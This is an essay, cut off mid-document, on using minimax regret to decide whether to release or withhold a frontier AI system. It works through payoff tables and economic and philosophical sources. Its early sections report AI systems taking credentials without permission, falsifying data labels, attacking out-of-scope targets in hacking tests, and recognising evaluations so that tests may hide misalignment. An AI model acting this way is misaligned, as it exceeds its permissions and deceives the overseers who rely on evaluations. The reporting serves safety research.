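# Minimax regret and the decision to release or withhold a frontier AI system

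## The release decision and what regret measures

Minimax regret is a rule for choosing between options when the possible outcomes are known but their probabilities are not. An option's regret in a given situation is the gap between its result and the best result available in that situation. The rule is to choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Statisticians and economists have studied it since the middle of the twentieth century. It fits a decision that AI companies now face, whether to release a very capable system that may be unsafe. Withholding a safe system forgoes its benefits, and releasing an unsafe one does harm. Minimax regret lets a company compare these losses without estimating how likely the system is to be safe.

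A frontier AI system is one at or near the limit of what AI can currently do. At present that usually means a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text, which can also write and run code, browse the web and operate other software. Releasing the system means letting people outside the company use it, and withholding it means keeping it inside the company. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the model's release on 3 September 2026, describes Astra as the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. OpenAI also judged it the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability, meaning that with the right tools and access it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released it with added safeguards. Withholding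 it would not have removed every danger, because OpenAI's staff were already using the model and the company's rules required safeguards for that use too.

In its account of the preparations, OpenAI distinguishes serious harm caused by malicious people using the system from serious harm caused by the system taking actions that nobody authorised. Alignment concerns the second kind. A system is aligned if it pursues what its developers and users intend, and misaligned if it pursues something else that could do serious harm. Dividing systems into aligned and misaligned is a simplification. When OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with Astra, an automated monitor flagged 34 responses for behaviour that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as taking a password-like credential from a running service without permission. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, received 73 such flags.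 Neither model received a flag at the highest severity, which OpenAI reserves for actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan.

### Why a test may not separate aligned from misaligned

A system with the wrong goal can pass its tests without trying to deceive anyone. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a simulated mouse trained to find cheese in mazes. The cheese is in the top-left corner of almost every training maze, so a mouse that has learned to go to the corner scores nearly as well as one that has learned to go to the cheese. The two behave differently only in mazes where the cheese is somewhere else.

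Language models add a further difficulty, because they can often recognise a test. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) uses "recognise" to mean only that a model behaves differently when its input looks like an evaluation, which does not require consciousness. If a misaligned system behaves well whenever it recognises a test, its test record will look like that of an aligned system, and the developer will learn little from it.

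Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests AI systems for deception, had three days to test a near-final version of Astra in six simulated settings built to reveal deceit or sabotage. For two of those days, Apollo could read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. At the second-highest reasoning setting, Astra wrote that it was under evaluation in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. At the highest setting, Astra did so in 50.6%. Its rates of misbehaviour were low. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Apollo concluded that the low rates gave no substantial evidence of alignment or misalignment, because the model recognised the test so often and the testing period was so short. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition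 Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a case from an Anthropic document in which an outside evaluator, for a similar reason, would not issue an alignment assessment at all.

Apollo's percentages count only what the model wrote down, and a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of two versions of Anthropic's Claude by the UK government's AI Security Institute. When the institute asked the models after an interaction whether it had been a test, the detection rate rose from 12.5% for Opus 4.5 to 45.5% for Opus 4.6. The rate at which the models raised the subject unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. Anyone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the newer model noticed tests less often. Anthropic says that its later model, Mythos 5, also has significant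 evaluation awareness that it does not always put into words.

Looking inside the model does not yet solve this. Donnelly and colleagues trained an open model to print a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it judged that it was being evaluated, without mentioning this in its reasoning. Because they knew what the sign meant, they could check whether methods for reading a model's internal activity found the right answer. They tried three families of methods without supplying the sign's meaning, and none recovered it reliably. The researchers considered this an easy setting because the model relied on conspicuous cues.

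Researchers can more easily measure how well models recognize a test when asked directly. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked each model a few questions about where each transcript came from. They scored each model by the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each of the three commercial families outscored the older ones. Li and colleagues treat these results as an upper limit on what a model would notice unasked. They had to assume that the models answered honestly, and their real-use transcripts came from public sources, which may differ from any one company's traffic.

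A model may recognise a test without acting on that recognition, and the evidence on whether models do act on it is mixed. Donnelly and colleagues cite experiments by Knecht and colleagues, who inserted remarks about being tested into the reasoning of open models, or deleted them, and found at most small effects on the answers. OpenAI repeated its coding comparison using only tasks where neither model's reasoning mentioned a test. Astra still drew about 57% fewer serious flags than its predecessor, so the improvement did not come from cases where a model mentioned a test. The comparison could not exclude tasks where a model recognised a test without mentioning it.

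Test recognition can make a misaligned system look safe, but it can also make a tolerable one look reckless. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking challenges, and Astra attacked targets outside the permitted scope in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra's reasoning often raised the possibility that the whole environment was fake. If it attacks such targets only when it correctly believes the environment is fake, the result overstates the danger. The institute had not determined whether this was the case when OpenAI published. Nobody has a dependable figure for how often test recognition distorts results in either direction.

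### When no probability is credible

A developer in this position might still ask for the probability that the system is misaligned. The economist Frank Knight argued in 1921 that such a probability does not always exist. He distinguished risk, where one can measure the chances, as in roulette, from uncertainty, where one cannot. Economists now often call the latter ambiguity. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, define ambiguity as the situation of someone who can list the possible states of the world but places no probability distribution over them. They give "Knightian uncertainty" and "deep uncertainty" as synonyms. Ambiguity covers only known unknowns, and a person who cannot name the possibilities is in a worse position.

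One reason to call misalignment ambiguous is that there is no track record from which to estimate its probability. Insurers can price fire risk because they have years of records on many similar houses. Frontier systems are few, each differs from the last in ways that matter, and there is no record of which past systems were actually misaligned. A prior, the probability assigned before considering the evidence at hand, would have to be based on something other than a track record.

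More testing may not reduce the uncertainty about how a system will behave after release. Dominitz and Manski write about surveys and medical trials, but their main point also applies to releasing AI. Suppose 60% of the people in a poll answer, and half of those support a proposal. Support among everyone polled could be anywhere from 30% (if no one who didn't answer agrees) to 70% (if all of them do). Polling ten times as many people at the same response rate would not narrow that range. Narrowing it requires a different kind of data or an assumption about the people who didn't answer, and Manski's "law of decreasing credibility" holds that conclusions become less believable as the assumptions behind them grow stronger. Before release, a system's behaviour in the world is like the views of the people who didn't answer. Running a thousand more tests of a kind that the model recognises is like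 collecting more answers from the people who did. Treating those tests as a sample of behaviour after release assumes that the model will behave the same way in both settings, which is what is in doubt. Manski calls firm conclusions drawn from such assumptions "incredible certitude", and he and Dominitz make the same criticism of subjective priors that have little credible basis.

Many economists reject this view. Milton Friedman denied that Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty was valid, because we may treat people as if they assigned a numerical probability to every conceivable event. By Friedman's reasoning, a developer who releases a system reveals a belief about the odds, whether or not she states it. The philosopher Jon Elster granted that one can always get a number, even a political scientist's probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but asked whether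 anyone would contemplate acting on it. His reply seems right, but it leaves open whether a rough range for the probability of misalignment might be defensible when a single figure is not. Anyone who has a credible single figure doesn't need minimax regret and can simply compare expected values.

### Options, states and regret

The vocabulary is easiest to learn from a small purchase. A traveller has to buy her train ticket home before a meeting, and she has no idea whether it will overrun. A fixed ticket costs £40, and changing it costs another £70. A flexible ticket costs £100 and is valid on any train.

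The two tickets are the options, the things the decision maker can do, and together they make up the menu. The states are the ways the world might be that she cannot observe when she chooses. Here there are two, since the meeting either ends on time or overruns. The payoff is the value of an option's outcome in a given state, here the money spent, written as a negative number. Regret is the best payoff available in that state minus the payoff of the option she chose.

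| Option | Payoff, on time | Payoff, overruns | Regret, on time | Regret, overruns | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ticket | −40 | −110 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Flexible ticket | −100 | −100 | 60 | 0 | 60 |

If the meeting ends on time, her best possible payoff is −40, and the flexible ticket falls 60 short of it. If the meeting overruns, her best possible payoff is −100, and the fixed ticket falls 10 short. Under minimax regret she chooses the fixed ticket, because its largest shortfall is 10 and the flexible ticket's is 60. She wouldn't have needed a decision rule if one ticket had been cheaper in both cases.

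In the notation of Dominitz and Manski, where w(c, s) is the payoff of option c in state s, the regret of c in s is

max over d of w(d, s) − w(c, s),

with d running over every option on the menu. One finds the largest value of this across the states for each c, and chooses the c for which that largest value is lowest. No probability appears anywhere. The calculation does need payoffs whose differences mean something across states, since it compares £60 lost in one state with £10 lost in another; a mere ranking of outcomes from best to worst would not do. For a release decision the options are to release and to withhold, and the states are "aligned" and "misaligned".

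### Where the rule came from

The statistician Abraham Wald developed a general theory of decisions under uncertainty, culminating in a 1950 book. Dominitz and Manski trace the study of maximin, the rule that picks the option whose worst payoff is best, to that book. Leonard Savage reviewed it in 1951 and objected to the pessimism of considering only the worst outcome. The traveller's choice illustrates his objection. Under maximin she buys the flexible ticket, because its worst payoff is −100 and the fixed ticket's is −110. She gives up £60 on a good day to save £10 on a bad one, but the £60 has no effect on the maximin choice. Savage proposed instead measuring each option against the best that one could have done in the same state, and this became minimax regret.

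Some textbooks name the rule after both Savage and the Swiss economist Jürg Niehans, who proposed a similar criterion in a German-language article in 1948. Savage, who is most often credited with this rule for choosing without probabilities, later became a leading defender of personal probability, the view Friedman relied on when he dismissed Knight. Savage supplied the main argument that people never have to choose without probabilities.

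### Other things called regret

Regret in Savage's sense is the payoff of the best action in the true state minus the payoff of the action taken, so it is the same whether or not anyone ever learns the true state. The everyday feeling of regret, by contrast, depends on finding out what one missed. In experiments with auctions where the highest bidder wins and pays her own bid, people bid more if they expect to learn the winning bid after losing. A developer who withholds an AI system may never discover whether it was aligned, but if it was, the benefit lost is just as large as if the developer had found out.

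Psychologists and economists also use the term "regret theory" for a model that David Bell, and separately Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden, set out in 1982. It describes people who anticipate regret and let it influence their choices. The model includes regret in the value a person places on each outcome, then weights those values by probability. It aims to explain how people actually choose, including some patterns that look irrational, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Minimax regret is a proposal about how people should choose, and it uses no probabilities for the states.

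Computer scientists also use regret as a target in training AI agents. Abdel Sadek and colleagues cite Savage and use his formula, but their options are the policies an agent might learn and their states are the mazes it might face. An adversary program keeps supplying the mazes where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. If a mouse has learned only to run to the corner, it soon meets mazes with the cheese elsewhere. The researchers prove that this method rules out this kind of failure under idealised training with a reliable reward for the true goal, whereas ordinary training on a fixed mix of mazes can allow it if mazes with the cheese outside the corner are rare enough. In their experiments, the regret-based methods did better than ordinary training but sometimes still failed. In the release decision, regret instead applies to the developers' choices about a system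 that already exists.

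## The calculation for a single system

Suppose a company has finished a frontier system and cannot tell whether it is aligned. If the company releases it, the world gains 100 units of value if the system is aligned and loses 400 if it is misaligned. Withholding it changes nothing in either case, so the payoff is 0. These numbers are illustrative, and the units could stand for money, lives or some mixture.

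| Option | Payoff, aligned | Payoff, misaligned | Regret, aligned | Regret, misaligned | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 100 | −400 | 0 | 400 | 400 |
| Withhold | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

If the system is aligned, the best payoff is 100, and withholding falls 100 short of it. If the system is misaligned, the best payoff is 0, and release falls 400 short. Under minimax regret, the company withholds because its largest possible shortfall is then 100 instead of 400.

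More generally, let B be the forgone benefit, which is what the company loses by withholding an aligned system, and let L be the release loss, which is what it loses by releasing a misaligned one. Releasing an aligned system or withholding a misaligned one causes no regret, so the largest regret is L for release and B for withholding. Minimax regret therefore favours release only if B is greater than L. In the example, the benefits would have to more than quadruple before the company released.

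The company only has to know which of B and L is larger, so it can use the rule with rough estimates. If B is 100, the rule gives the same answer whether L is 150 or 15 million. The answer alone therefore doesn't show whether the decision was close.

### The break-even probability

A company with a credible probability of misalignment could compare expected values instead, weighting each payoff by its chance of occurring. Call the probability of misalignment p. The expected value of release is

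(1 − p) × B − p × L,

and the expected value of withholding is 0. Release is better when the expression is positive, which happens when

p < B / (B + L).

The fraction on the right is the break-even probability. In the example it is 100/500, or 20%. If the chance of misalignment is 10%, release has an expected value of 90 − 40 = 50, so the company should release the system. If the chance is 30%, the expected value is 70 − 120 = −50, so the company should withhold it.

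At a probability of exactly 50%, the condition for release becomes B > L, which is also the condition under minimax regret. With two options and two states, minimax regret selects the same option as expected value at even odds, whatever the payoffs. Suppose release has payoff a if the system is aligned and b if it is misaligned, while withholding has payoffs c and d in those states. If release is better when the system is aligned and withholding is better when it is misaligned, the regret of withholding an aligned system is a − c and the regret of releasing a misaligned one is d − b. Minimax regret favors release if a − c > d − b, which is the same as a + b > c + d. It therefore selects the option whose two payoffs have the larger total. In the example, the totals are −300 for release and 0 for withholding.

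This result is awkward for anyone who adopted minimax regret to avoid probabilities. The "principle of insufficient reason" tells people who know nothing about the odds to treat every possibility as equally likely. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context*, considers this principle essentially arbitrary, because ignorance supports 50% no more than any other figure. If he is right, a critic may ask why minimax regret is any better, since it reaches the same verdict.

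A defender can answer that the two methods agree here for different reasons. Minimax regret compares the losses from two possible mistakes without using their probabilities. The methods also stop agreeing on larger problems, such as when the company can partially release the system. But the critic's point matters in practice. A company with good grounds to put misalignment at 10% would give up an expected 50 units by following minimax regret, because it would be acting as if the chance were 50%.

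The two methods give different verdicts because minimax regret uses only each option's largest regret, however unlikely the state in which it occurs. Using regret as the measure does not cause the difference. Anderson and Zachary (2022) point out in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* that minimising expected regret always leads to the same choice as minimising expected cost. In the example, the expected regret of release is p × 400 and that of withholding is (1 − p) × 100. Both equal 80 when p is 20%, the same break-even point as before.

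In *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, Kaivanto (2025) derives the same break-even point from signal detection theory, the mathematics of deciding from noisy evidence whether something is present. He divides the expected loss from wrongly blocking an innovation by the expected loss from wrongly allowing it. When the available science cannot distinguish harmful innovations from harmless ones at all, the better choice under his model is to block if this ratio is below 1 and to allow if it is above 1. For the release decision, the ratio is (1 − p) × B divided by p × L, which is 2.25 when the chance of misalignment is 10%, 1 when it is 20%, and about 0.58 when it is 30%.

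A company whose tests reveal little because the system recognises them is close to the case that Kaivanto describes. His model still needs a probability of harm assigned before testing, so it does not remove the ambiguity, but it does help to settle a political argument. The precautionary principle calls for protection against serious harm before the science is certain. Its supporters often see themselves as opponents of the "innovation principle", which industry groups in Europe promoted from 2013 and which asks regulators to account for effects on innovation. Kaivanto argues that the weak versions of both principles amount to counting both kinds of mistake, B and L, and so do not conflict.

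### Looking only at the worst payoff

Maximin compares the worst payoff of each option, which is −L for release and 0 for withholding. A company using maximin therefore withholds whenever L is positive, no matter how large B is. It would withhold a system that might do a million units of good if the system might also do one unit of harm. With B fixed at 100, the rules compare as follows.

| Release loss (L) | Break-even probability | Minimax regret | Maximin |
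|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 66.7% | Release | Withhold |
| 100 | 50% | Tie | Withhold |
| 400 | 20% | Withhold | Withhold |
| 10,000 | 1% | Withhold | Withhold |

*Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (Stewart, 2025) lists minimax regret alongside maximin as a conservative rule. The label suits maximin better, because minimax regret guards against the worse mistake, which is sometimes withholding. When L is 50, a company using minimax regret would release the system even if the true chance of misalignment were 80%, where release has an expected value of −20.

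Economists have often objected that maximin makes sense only for someone with infinite risk aversion. Anderson and Zachary show what this means mathematically, using a standard formula for the satisfaction a person gets from a payoff z, 1 − exp(−kz), where a higher k means a greater dislike of risk. As k grows without limit, the worst possible outcome comes to dominate the decision, however unlikely it is. For example, if a system has a one-in-a-million chance of doing 1 unit of harm and otherwise brings a gain of a million units, someone who follows the formula would withhold it once k exceeds about 14.

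Sunstein rejects this objection because calling a person absurdly risk-averse requires knowing that the bad outcome is unlikely, and under ambiguity nobody knows that. His logic seems right, but the objection applies again once the company can say that the chance of harm is small, even if it cannot say how small.

Anderson and Zachary also compared the rules on problems with two equally likely scenarios and three options, drawing every cost at random between 0 and 1. Choosing the option with the lowest worst-case cost, which is maximin expressed in costs, gave an average cost of 0.343, while minimax regret gave 0.329. The best possible average, from always choosing the option with the lowest expected cost, is 0.325. The test favors minimax regret because the scenarios are equally likely, and in that case the rule often picks the option with the lowest expected cost. The result is therefore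 only modest evidence against maximin.

### When maximin is reasonable

The philosopher Rawls (1999), maximin's best-known defender, used it in *A Theory of Justice* to support his principles for a just society, but did not recommend it for every decision. He compared the principles to those a person would choose if an enemy were going to decide their place in the society. Applied to release, this would mean choosing as though an enemy could make the system misaligned after the company had committed itself.

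As Sunstein recounts, Rawls thought maximin plausible when three conditions hold together: nobody can assign trustworthy probabilities to the outcomes, the person choosing cares very little, if at all, about gains beyond the minimum that maximin secures, and the options that maximin rules out could lead to results that one could hardly accept. In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner turned these conditions into a version of the precautionary principle, adding that the threats must be realistic so that people cannot use far-fetched disasters to justify drastic measures.

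Gardiner gives an example with two gambles. In the first, you either receive $100 or get shot. In the second, you either receive $50 or get a slap on the wrist. You have no idea of the odds in either. Maximin selects the second gamble, and few would object, because the chance of an extra $50 matters so little compared with the risk of being shot. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, Gardiner also sees buying insurance as an everyday case that fits his principle.

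Some of these conditions fit a frontier AI system fairly well. A company may have no trustworthy probability of misalignment, because the system has no track record and models can recognise tests. The potential harm may also be unacceptable. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) cites a 2022 survey in which more than a third of AI researchers said that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. The three legal scholars argue that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. They accept that most experts who warn of this risk do not call it probable, but argue that the harm could be so great that states are not permitted to wait for agreement on its probability.

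The condition about caring little for gains is much harder to meet. Sunstein writes that eliminating the worst cases associated with AI would also mean losing "extraordinary gains in terms of money, health, safety and more". He makes the same point about genetically modified crops, where strict regulation might remove a cheap source of food for very poor people. Gardiner had used those crops, and Elster nuclear power, as examples of where precaution was justified. Sunstein thinks both examples now look badly out of date, and he takes this as a warning about applying such arguments to particular technologies.

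Taken strictly, the condition makes the case for maximin almost trivial. Everyone agrees that one should pay a dollar to remove an unknown risk of catastrophe. People disagree when safety is expensive, and in those cases they do care about what they give up. Sunstein imagines a society that faces many possible catastrophes of unknown probability and other serious dangers that are quite likely. If it spends heavily to remove even one of the catastrophes, it may have nothing left for a serious danger with a 90% chance of occurring.

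In the basic release decision, the condition also removes most of the disagreement between maximin and minimax regret. The two rules conflict only when B is greater than L. The company could then gain more from release than it could lose, so it can hardly claim to care little about the gains. When B is much smaller than L, both rules favour withholding. Someone who applies maximin only under Rawls's conditions will therefore make the same choice here as someone who uses minimax regret, provided that the payoffs reflect how much the company cares about each outcome.

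That proviso matters to some defenders of maximin. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Aldred (2013) interprets "caring little for gains" as a claim that some outcomes are so bad that no potential gain can outweigh them. On this reading, the condition would hold even if the benefits of AI were enormous. It would not hold in the running example, because setting L at 400 implies that a benefit of more than 400 would outweigh the loss. Anyone who thinks no benefit could compensate for human extinction could not give L a finite value.

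Refusing to do so has a drawback, which Kaivanto explains when he discusses stronger precautionary principles, such as one that would block an activity until science shows that the damage will not occur. He argues that such principles treat safety as a "protected value", which people will not trade for anything else. This conflicts with the continuity axiom, a standard assumption in decision theory. The axiom implies that a small enough chance of a terrible outcome can be worth accepting for a better chance of a good one. People accept such a chance when they cross a busy road to buy a newspaper. Kaivanto also notes that advocates of innovation can hold protected values of their own, and then neither side can offer the other a trade.

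A more practical argument for maximin is that it needs only a ranking of outcomes, unlike minimax regret. A company might be confident that a catastrophe would be worse than a year without a useful product but have no idea how much worse. It could then apply maximin but could not calculate regret. This is a real advantage because B and L are hard to estimate. Kaivanto doubts that anyone can credibly identify the losses from a wrong decision for general-purpose AI models.

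Sunstein does not reject maximin outright, but he would ask how bad the worst case is compared with the other bad outcomes, and how much one loses by avoiding it. In one of his examples, allowing a new technology would produce at best $2 billion a year in net benefits and at worst a net loss of $10 million. A government following maximin would ban the technology, but Sunstein suggests that a government might reasonably allow it if a $10 million loss is not a big deal. Minimax regret also favors allowing it, since the regret of a ban could reach $2 billion and the regret of permission only $10 million. Sunstein's questions are close to an informal regret calculation, and answering them also requires at least a rough idea of the differences between outcomes.

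His conclusion is still fairly cautious. He thinks strong protective measures are reasonable when a genuine catastrophe has an unknown probability and waiting to learn more would be imprudent, and he includes AI among these cases. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) questions whether any single rule could capture such judgments. It disputes Gardiner's claim that his principle matches people's intuitions about clear cases, and proposes that a few precautionary practices from navigation match them better.

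### Harm that would happen anyway

Maximin and minimax regret can also disagree when one of the possible harms would occur whatever the decision maker did. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 1997 example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, in which a lake seems to be dying. Adding iron acetate might save it, but would harm the land animals that drink from it. Some scientists think the iron acetate will save the lake, some think the lake will recover by itself, and others think it will die either way. Hansson values the death of the lake at −12 and the harm to the animals at −5.

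| Option | Chemical saves the lake | Lake recovers by itself | Lake dies anyway | Worst payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron acetate | −5 | −5 | −17 | −17 | 5 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 | −12 | 7 |

Maximin favours doing nothing, because the worst possible result of adding the chemical is a dead lake and harmed animals. Minimax regret favours adding the chemical. If the lake will die either way, its death adds no regret to either option, so the only regret from adding the chemical is the 5 units of harm to the animals. Doing nothing has a regret of 7 if the chemical would have worked.

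Hansson sided with maximin because he took precaution to mean avoiding the worst outcomes. Chisholm and Clarke had argued in 1993 that minimax regret suits precaution better. They showed that it supports a protective measure that may not work, as long as the damage from doing without it is large enough. In Hansson's example, minimax regret favours the chemical whenever the death of the lake is worse than −10. Although people recommend maximin as a way to prevent disasters, it never favours the chemical, even if the lake is priceless, because the chemical always makes the worst case slightly worse.

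Anderson and Zachary make a similar point about long-term planning. If every option does badly in one disastrous scenario, the choice under maximin depends on small differences within that scenario, even if another option would do far better in every other scenario. They give the example of planning Britain's electricity supply without knowing whether homes will switch to hydrogen heating. The switch would require costly infrastructure, but that cost would be the same whatever generating capacity the planners chose. Under maximin, the cost could still determine the choice by making the switch the worst scenario for every plan. Under minimax regret it cancels out, because a plan's regret is the difference between its result and the best result possible in the same scenario.

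Even if an AI company withholds its system, a rival's release may cause harm. Suppose that a rival is about to release a similar system, which is misaligned if the company's own system is. Withholding would then no longer prevent most of the harm. If the rival's release alone would cause a loss of 350 and both releases together a loss of 400, withholding has a payoff of −350 in the misaligned state. The table below shows this case first, then one in which the rival's system would also deliver 70 of the 100 units of benefit if aligned.

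| What the rival brings | Option | Payoff, aligned | Payoff, misaligned | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm only | Release | 100 | −400 | 50 |
| Harm only | Withhold | 0 | −350 | 100 |
| Harm and benefit | Release | 100 | −400 | 50 |
| Harm and benefit | Withhold | 70 | −350 | 30 |

When the rival brings only harm, the regret of releasing a misaligned system falls from 400 to 50, because 350 of the loss would have occurred even if the company had withheld it. The regret of withholding an aligned system is still 100, so under minimax regret the company now releases. Under maximin it still withholds, because −350 is better than −400, and it would do so even if withholding reduced the loss by only 1 unit. But Gardiner's version of maximin would probably not apply here, because it makes sense only when the minimum it guarantees is acceptable, and a loss of 350 is nearly as bad as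 the loss of 400 that withholding avoids.

The assumption that the rival brings only harm is implausible. A rival willing to release a misaligned system would presumably release an aligned one too, and its customers would get many of the same benefits. If they receive 70 of the 100 units, the world loses only 30 when the company withholds an aligned system. That is less than the 50 units of harm the company would add by releasing a misaligned one, so under minimax regret it again withholds.

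In general, if a rival would deliver b of the benefits and h of the harm anyway, minimax regret favours release only when B − b is greater than L − h. Someone who argues that "they will release it anyway" has to apply the argument to the benefits as well as the harm. If the rival would reproduce 80% of both, the company's own contribution shrinks to 20 units of benefit or 80 of harm, and the verdict is the same as it would be without the rival. The argument favours release only if the rival would reproduce a larger share of the harm than of the benefits, and in the running example that share has to be considerably larger because the total harm is four times the total benefit.

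The rival changes the break-even probability in the same way. It rises from 20% to 66.7% if the rival brings only harm, and to 37.5% if the rival also delivers 70 units of benefit. A company that has an estimate of the probability of misalignment should therefore calculate the break-even point from the benefit and harm that its own release would add.

These calculations take the rival's behaviour as fixed. Anderson and Zachary similarly assume that the decision does not affect the scenarios, while acknowledging that real decisions can make the outcomes that favour them more likely. Two AI companies may well influence each other. Suppose both face the payoffs in the harm-only case. If each expects the other to release, minimax regret will lead both to release, and a misaligned system will cause the world a loss of 400. If each expects the other to withhold, both will withhold and the loss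 will be 0. Either expectation would prove correct, and the calculation gives neither company a reason to start with one rather than the other.

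## How large the two regrets are

The figures in the running example, 100 for B and 400 for L, are arbitrary. Economists and philosophers have tried to produce less arbitrary ones. Most of their models compare expected values and report the break-even probability, the highest risk of catastrophe worth accepting. If it is above 50%, minimax regret favours release. Published estimates range from below 1% to above 99%, and much of the spread comes from different assumptions about what is valuable.

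### Economic growth

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023, published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024) weighs faster growth against extinction. Jones supposes that AI could raise consumption growth from 2% to 10% a year, but that adopting it carries a one-time risk of killing everyone. He values a year of an average American's life at about $250,000, roughly six times what that person consumes in a year, and gives extinction a value of 0. L is then the value of the future people would have without AI, and B is what AI would add to it.

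The answer depends heavily on how much good extra consumption does. Economists usually assume that an extra dollar matters less the more a person has, but they differ over how quickly the benefit falls. In one version of Jones's model (with a coefficient of relative risk aversion of 2), wellbeing today is 6, death is 0, and no amount of consumption can raise wellbeing above 7. In another version (with a coefficient of 1.01), the ceiling is 106. The table gives B and L for both versions, in years of present-day consumption per person. Jones reports the break-even probabilities, and the other figures follow from his assumptions.

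| What aligned AI brings | Ceiling | B | L | Break-even probability | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 7 | 17 | 325 | 4.9% | Withhold |
| Unlimited consumption | 7 | 25 | 325 | 7.1% | Withhold |
| 10% growth, death rate halved | 7 | 133 | 325 | 29.0% | Withhold |
| 10% growth | 106 | 189 | 350 | 35.0% | Withhold |
| 10% growth, death rate halved | 106 | 467 | 350 | 57.2% | Release |
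| Unlimited consumption | 106 | 4,950 | 350 | 93.4% | Release |

With the low ceiling, even unlimited consumption is worth only 25, because people are already near the top of the scale and ordinary growth would take them most of the remaining way. Halving the death rate is worth far more. The ceiling on consumption barely limits this gain because it comes from extra years of life, which are also what extinction takes away.

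If wellbeing could rise without limit as consumption grew, unlimited consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds that unappealing and notes that much of economics assumes a limit. His preference seems reasonable, but it is a judgment about wellbeing that no test of an AI system could confirm.

The model is also very sensitive to the size of the risk. In a simpler version, AI has a 1% chance of ending the world each year it runs. If wellbeing has no ceiling, society should run it for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction in return for a 55-fold rise in consumption. If the chance is 2% a year, society should switch it off immediately. Jones describes the two risk figures as "completely made up", and his results are better evidence of which factors affect the answer than of the answer itself.

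AI may also do much less for growth. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) cites the economist Daron Acemoglu for the view that AI's effect might fizzle out. As an illustration, if aligned AI permanently raised consumption by 1%, B would be about a quarter of a year's consumption in Jones's model with the low ceiling. If misalignment still meant extinction, L would be about 1,300 times as large as B.

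But a company shouldn't compare a modest B for one kind of system with a catastrophic L for another. Jones points out that the kind of AI that could transform living standards is also the kind most likely to threaten human survival. A system that can add only 1% to consumption may be incapable of ending the world.

### Longer lives

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom reaches a very different balance by concentrating on medicine. He compares developing superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, to risky heart surgery for a patient who will otherwise die. He counts only people now alive, who have about 40 years left on average. He supposes that an aligned superintelligence could help medicine hold everyone's annual risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Each person then loses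 about 1,360 years of life if an aligned system is withheld, and about 40 if a misaligned system is released and kills everyone.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also considers a gain of only 20 years, a discount on later years, and a higher quality of life. Bostrom gives the break-even figures in the first two rows below, and the remaining figures follow from his assumptions.

| Effect of aligned AI on people now alive | B (years) | L (years) | Break-even probability | Minimax regret |
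|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy rises from 40 to 60 | 20 | 40 | 33.3% | Withhold |
| Life expectancy rises from 40 to 1,400 | 1,360 | 40 | 97.1% | Release |
| As above, with later years discounted at 3% a year | 14.4 | 18.2 | 44% | Withhold |
| As above, and life is also twice as good | 46.9 | 18.2 | 72% | Release |

Without discounting or a change in quality, the verdict switches when remaining life expectancy passes 80 years, double what people have now. Discounting matters because most of the 1,360 extra years lie centuries away. In the 1,400-year case, any discount rate above about 2.4% a year reverses the verdict. Bostrom is discussing pure time preference, which means caring less about something only because it happens later. Many philosophers would refuse to apply it to people's lives.

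A person might also think that someone who reaches about 70 has had a full life and gains little from living much longer. That view would remove most of the 1,360 years from B, but Bostrom rejects it because he thinks people confuse being old with the illness and loneliness that now tend to accompany old age.

An average also hides disagreements between people. Suppose AI would add 20 years to everyone's life. An 80-year-old with 8 years left has a B of 20 and an L of 8, so minimax regret favours release for her. A 20-year-old with 60 years left has the same B but an L of 60, so the rule favours withholding for him. Bostrom concludes that the old, the sick and the poor should, other things equal, want superintelligence sooner. But *full speed ahead*, a reply to Bostrom by a 58-year-old who worries that AI will kill him before he is 65, calls the acceleration of AI "abhorrent".

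### Damage, loss of control and extinction

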